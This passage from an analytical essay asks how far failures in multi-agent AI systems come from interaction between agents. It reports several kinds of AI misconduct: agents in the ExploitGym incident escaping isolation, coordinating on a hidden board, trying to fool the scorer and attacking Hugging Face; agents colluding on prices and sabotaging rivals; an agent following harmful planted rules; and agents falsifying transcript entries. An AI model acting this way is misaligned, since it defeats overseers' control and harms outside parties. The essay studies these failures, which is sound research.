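| 1 | Idle | Idle | Normal |
| 2 | Idle | Active | Failure |
| 3 | Active | Idle | Failure |
| 4 | Active | Active | Normal |

Neither agent's activity alone helps to predict a failure, but the two together predict it exactly, so the log contains one bit of synergy. Shuffling agent B's record would remove this synergy, so the real log's synergy would look highly significant by comparison. But the failures would continue if someone switched off both agents. Shuffling tests whether the agents' records are related, and a common input can make them related even when neither agent influences the other.

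A log can also fail to reveal an interaction that caused the failure. If one agent persuades another to adopt a wrong answer that determines the outcome, either agent's answer predicts the failure equally well. The log then contains redundancy and no synergy, although the exchange may have caused the failure. Two copies of a model with a shared blind spot would leave the same pattern. Redundancy can also make Riedl's score negative. If the present group error provides one bit about the next error, and so does each of the ten guesses, then S = 1 − 10 = −9.

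These problems are relevant to a proposal by Riedl and Rosas (2026). In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, they argue that researchers should call a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Claims that follow this definition would improve on informal ones because a test could refute them. But the definition would exclude some interaction-emergent failures, such as when a group fails because everyone copies the first speaker and the same agents would have done better apart.

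Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that rival definitions of redundancy rest on requirements that can't all hold at once, so researchers have to choose a definition that suits the problem. The full decomposition also becomes intractable with six or more sources. Researchers therefore usually settle for pairs, trios or summary scores, and may miss patterns that involve the whole group.

### What a failure label describes

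Most people who study logs classify them by reading. The best-known attempt, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), analyzed more than 200 traces, or records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. The paper's taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories: specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification.

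When three annotators first labeled five traces independently, their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They merged, split and rewrote the labels over several rounds, and eventually reached 0.88 on 15 traces. A language model that applied the finished labels scored 0.77 against the human experts. Different readers can therefore use the labels consistently, but this doesn't show that a label identifies what caused a failure, since readers can agree that an agent ignored a colleague's advice without knowing whether following it would have helped.

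Cemri and colleagues classify 37% of failures as inter-agent misalignment, but interaction may not have caused all of them. The category includes agents that drift away from the task and agents whose actions contradict their own stated reasoning, and an agent working alone can do either.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same labels to its own agents' runs, reports how often each one occurred. Inter-agent misalignment made up 32.3% in total:

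| Label | Frequency | Does it require another agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions contradict the agent's reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | No |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | No, if a user's request was unclear |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | No |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes |
| Withholds information | 0.8% | Usually |

Only 2.7 of the 32.3 points come from labels that clearly concern what one agent passes to another. Failures under the other labels in this category might sometimes result from an exchange too, for instance if one agent's message distracted another from its task. Interaction could also cause failures in the other two categories. Two agents may keep each other in a loop, which MAST counts as step repetition under specification issues. A checker may approve a bad program because the agent that wrote it described it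 persuasively, which MAST counts as incorrect verification.

Some failures in group systems happen before the group is formed. In AgentVerse, a framework that assembles a team for each task, a model first has to list the team members in a required format. *MASLab* (2025) found that, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting mistakes accounted for 53% of AgentVerse's errors on one set of exam questions and 57% on a mathematics test. A single agent that answered directly would avoid this failure because it would not have to produce the list.

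The labels also depend on the systems that researchers study. MAST came from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of MAST's failure modes don't arise when every agent keeps its own private context, and other failures appear that MAST has no label for. Rare modes are also easy to miss. When Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their 3,211 failed discussions, 50 traces included every broad category, but 200 included only 91.9% of the detailed labels. Among the rarest labels were sycophancy and poor information sharing, which both directly concern how agents treat one another.

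Larger collections of labeled traces will help researchers study rare failure modes but won't show what causes failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) mentions a later MAST release of more than 1,600 traces and says that research found better models won't be enough to fix these failures. Cemri and colleagues had presented this as a conjecture in April 2025, and testing it would mean running the same systems with better models. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) calls labeled failures with explicit root causes "extremely scarce".

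### Cases from live agents and swarms

A case report can show that something is possible, which was the aim of *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, and the report describes eleven cases. The researchers did not try to estimate failure rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. For example, several people failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

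In most of the eleven cases, a human manipulated one agent. For example, an agent called Ash disabled its own email program to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had asked it to keep. Ash shared a chat server with other agents, but the report does not describe any of them contributing to this decision. Such a case is evidence about an agent with access to tools rather than about interaction between agents.

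Two cases come closer to showing a failure that comes from interaction. In one, a human told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. If this counts as a failure, it is interaction-emergent, because the conversation needed both agents. But it followed directly from the human's instruction, and a tester could have predicted it by running one agent with a scripted partner. In the other case, a human persuaded Ash to adopt rules from a document that the human could edit, then added harmful ones. Ash followed them and sent other agents a link to the document. The record shows how the rules could have spread, but Ash caused the harm it describes.

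Agents also helped one another. One taught another how to download research papers on a differently configured machine. In another exchange, an agent warned that a researcher was manipulating another agent, and the two agents agreed on a safer policy.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes more controlled trials. In several of them, the main alternative to interaction as an explanation is that copies of one model behave alike. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", without copying one another. Identical names could still cause trouble in a shared repository, but that trouble would depend on both the agents' similarity and their shared workspace.

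In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent's requests made it harder for the others to get jobs accepted, but an agent might have sent requests just as often if it had been the only one. Giving one agent a simulated queue that is always full would show whether it behaves this way without real competitors.

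In a pricing game, Anthropic gave between three and eight sellers the same costs and told each to maximize its own profit. Sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without any direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. They therefore didn't need private messages to collude, but the list also let them communicate. The experiment lacked a condition in which sellers couldn't see one another's prices. If sellers in that condition settled on the same high price, their similarity would be enough to explain it.

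In one trial, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups of other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. The main rival to interaction as an explanation for the failures is the division of information. A lone agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If the four had voted without talking, each would presumably have followed the misleading shared facts, and the group would almost always have been wrong. Discussion therefore probably helped, but not enough to undo the harm from dividing the information.

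In another trial, conflicting instructions made some dispute unavoidable. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals. A lone agent could not have failed this way, because it would have had no rival. The conflict in the instructions doesn't fully explain the results, because the models resolved it differently. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the dispute ended by force or not at all. Testing an agent against a scripted rival could show how much of this depends on how the agent responds to obstruction and how much on several rounds of mutual retaliation.

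One trial compared interacting agents with independent ones, although it measured success rather than failure. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents working independently. But the agents with the forum used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within assigned parts of the code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in those parts, the two methods found a similar number per token. Most of the apparent advantage of cooperation therefore came from using more tokens and searching more widely.

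### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared internal system. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access to the records for six days and could redact private information from their report. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own published report.

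The agents' main goal was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that the agents passed information to one another. One agent discovered a weakness at Hugging Face and posted it on the message board, and another reproduced it. The share of agents active on the board who took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents also gave one another assignments. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that came from a single coordinator. Some agents hesitated to sacrifice their own task for an experiment that would help the others, but went ahead after their peers pressed them.

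Other similarities arose without copying. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea. The practice then spread, and one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it was copying a mailbox it had just inspected. A matching idea or name is therefore weak evidence that one copy of a model influenced another, as the 18 identical branch names show. A long random string is much better evidence, because if one agent posts it and another uses it, the second almost certainly got it from the first.

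Even the agents' tendency to communicate may have come from training rather than from other agents' messages. On July 6, before the test began, OpenAI replaced the shared system and erased all of the earlier agents' messages. By July 8, new agents had started another board. Several hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board set up the one that became the main board. OpenAI has stated that its agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May.

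The agents shared several other possible causes:

- About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. ExploitGym's own developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its programs.
- According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have made them more willing to follow a peer's instructions.
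- Many had read the paper that describes the test, and believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers.

That last belief was false, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agents had already found a simpler way to cheat that would have earned full marks, but they kept looking because they thought the scorer would catch them. Each agent could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the paper by itself, or accepted it from the board. Messages that repeat the claim don't show which happened, because we would expect to see them in either case.

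OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and another, overlapping set of 1,196 by searching for contact with the board. Neither set provides a comparison group of similar agents that never encountered the board. The figure of over 90% therefore describes agents already on the board, and there is no rate for isolated agents to compare it with.

The records have weaknesses. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests, and many are missing short passages. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and they warn that its analyses contained mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about. These problems probably don't undermine the main counts, but fine judgments about why an agent joined are less reliable as a result.

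How much of the incident can be attributed to interaction also depends on which outcome is considered. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents had a one in 1,000 chance of finding and using the weakness. On average, 1.2 of them would attack, so the exchange would account for nearly all of the 700 attackers. But the chance that at least one agent would attack is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The exchange could therefore be the main cause of the attack's scale but make only a moderate difference to whether an attack happened at all.

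The agents' behavior before they found the board is the closest the record comes to a test of agents working separately. Many had already begun looking for ways to cheat, which led them to the board. The agent that set up the main board had spent about seven hours probing the shared system before it posted a request for help. It had noticed that other agents were using the system but had not yet read any messages from them. So overstepping the rules didn't require encouragement from other agents. However, the early behavior was much more limited than the later attack, and the transcripts come only from agents that went on to find the board, so any that began to cheat but stopped would be missing.

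Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. That seems plausible, because some agents gave up their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But nobody has run a single long-running agent for comparison. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover the conditions in which they occurred, how agents would behave in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. The agreed scope of this investigation did not include the last two.

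Several reruns could distinguish between the explanations. Each would use a sealed copy of the test, with a simulated outside company in place of the real one.

| Rerun | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The same agents and tasks, with no means of communicating | How often separate agents overstep, and how far they go |
| One agent with the whole group's computing budget | Whether more computation is enough |
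| A board that contains only unrelated messages | The effect of finding other agents at all |
| The recorded board without the post about the weakness | The effect of that discovery |
| The recorded board without requests from coordinators | The effect of assignments and pressure |
| Agents without training in collaboration | Whether that training made them easier to recruit |

The experimenter should also run solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without the board. If agents attacked only when they had both an impossible task and a board, the interaction contrast would be large and positive. If isolated agents with impossible tasks attacked just as often as those with a board, the board would have made little difference to each agent's decision.

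These reruns may be difficult to do on the model that matters most, the internal one behind about 95% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but it was behind only about 5% of the agents, and in the incident it ran without some of its usual safeguards against hacking.
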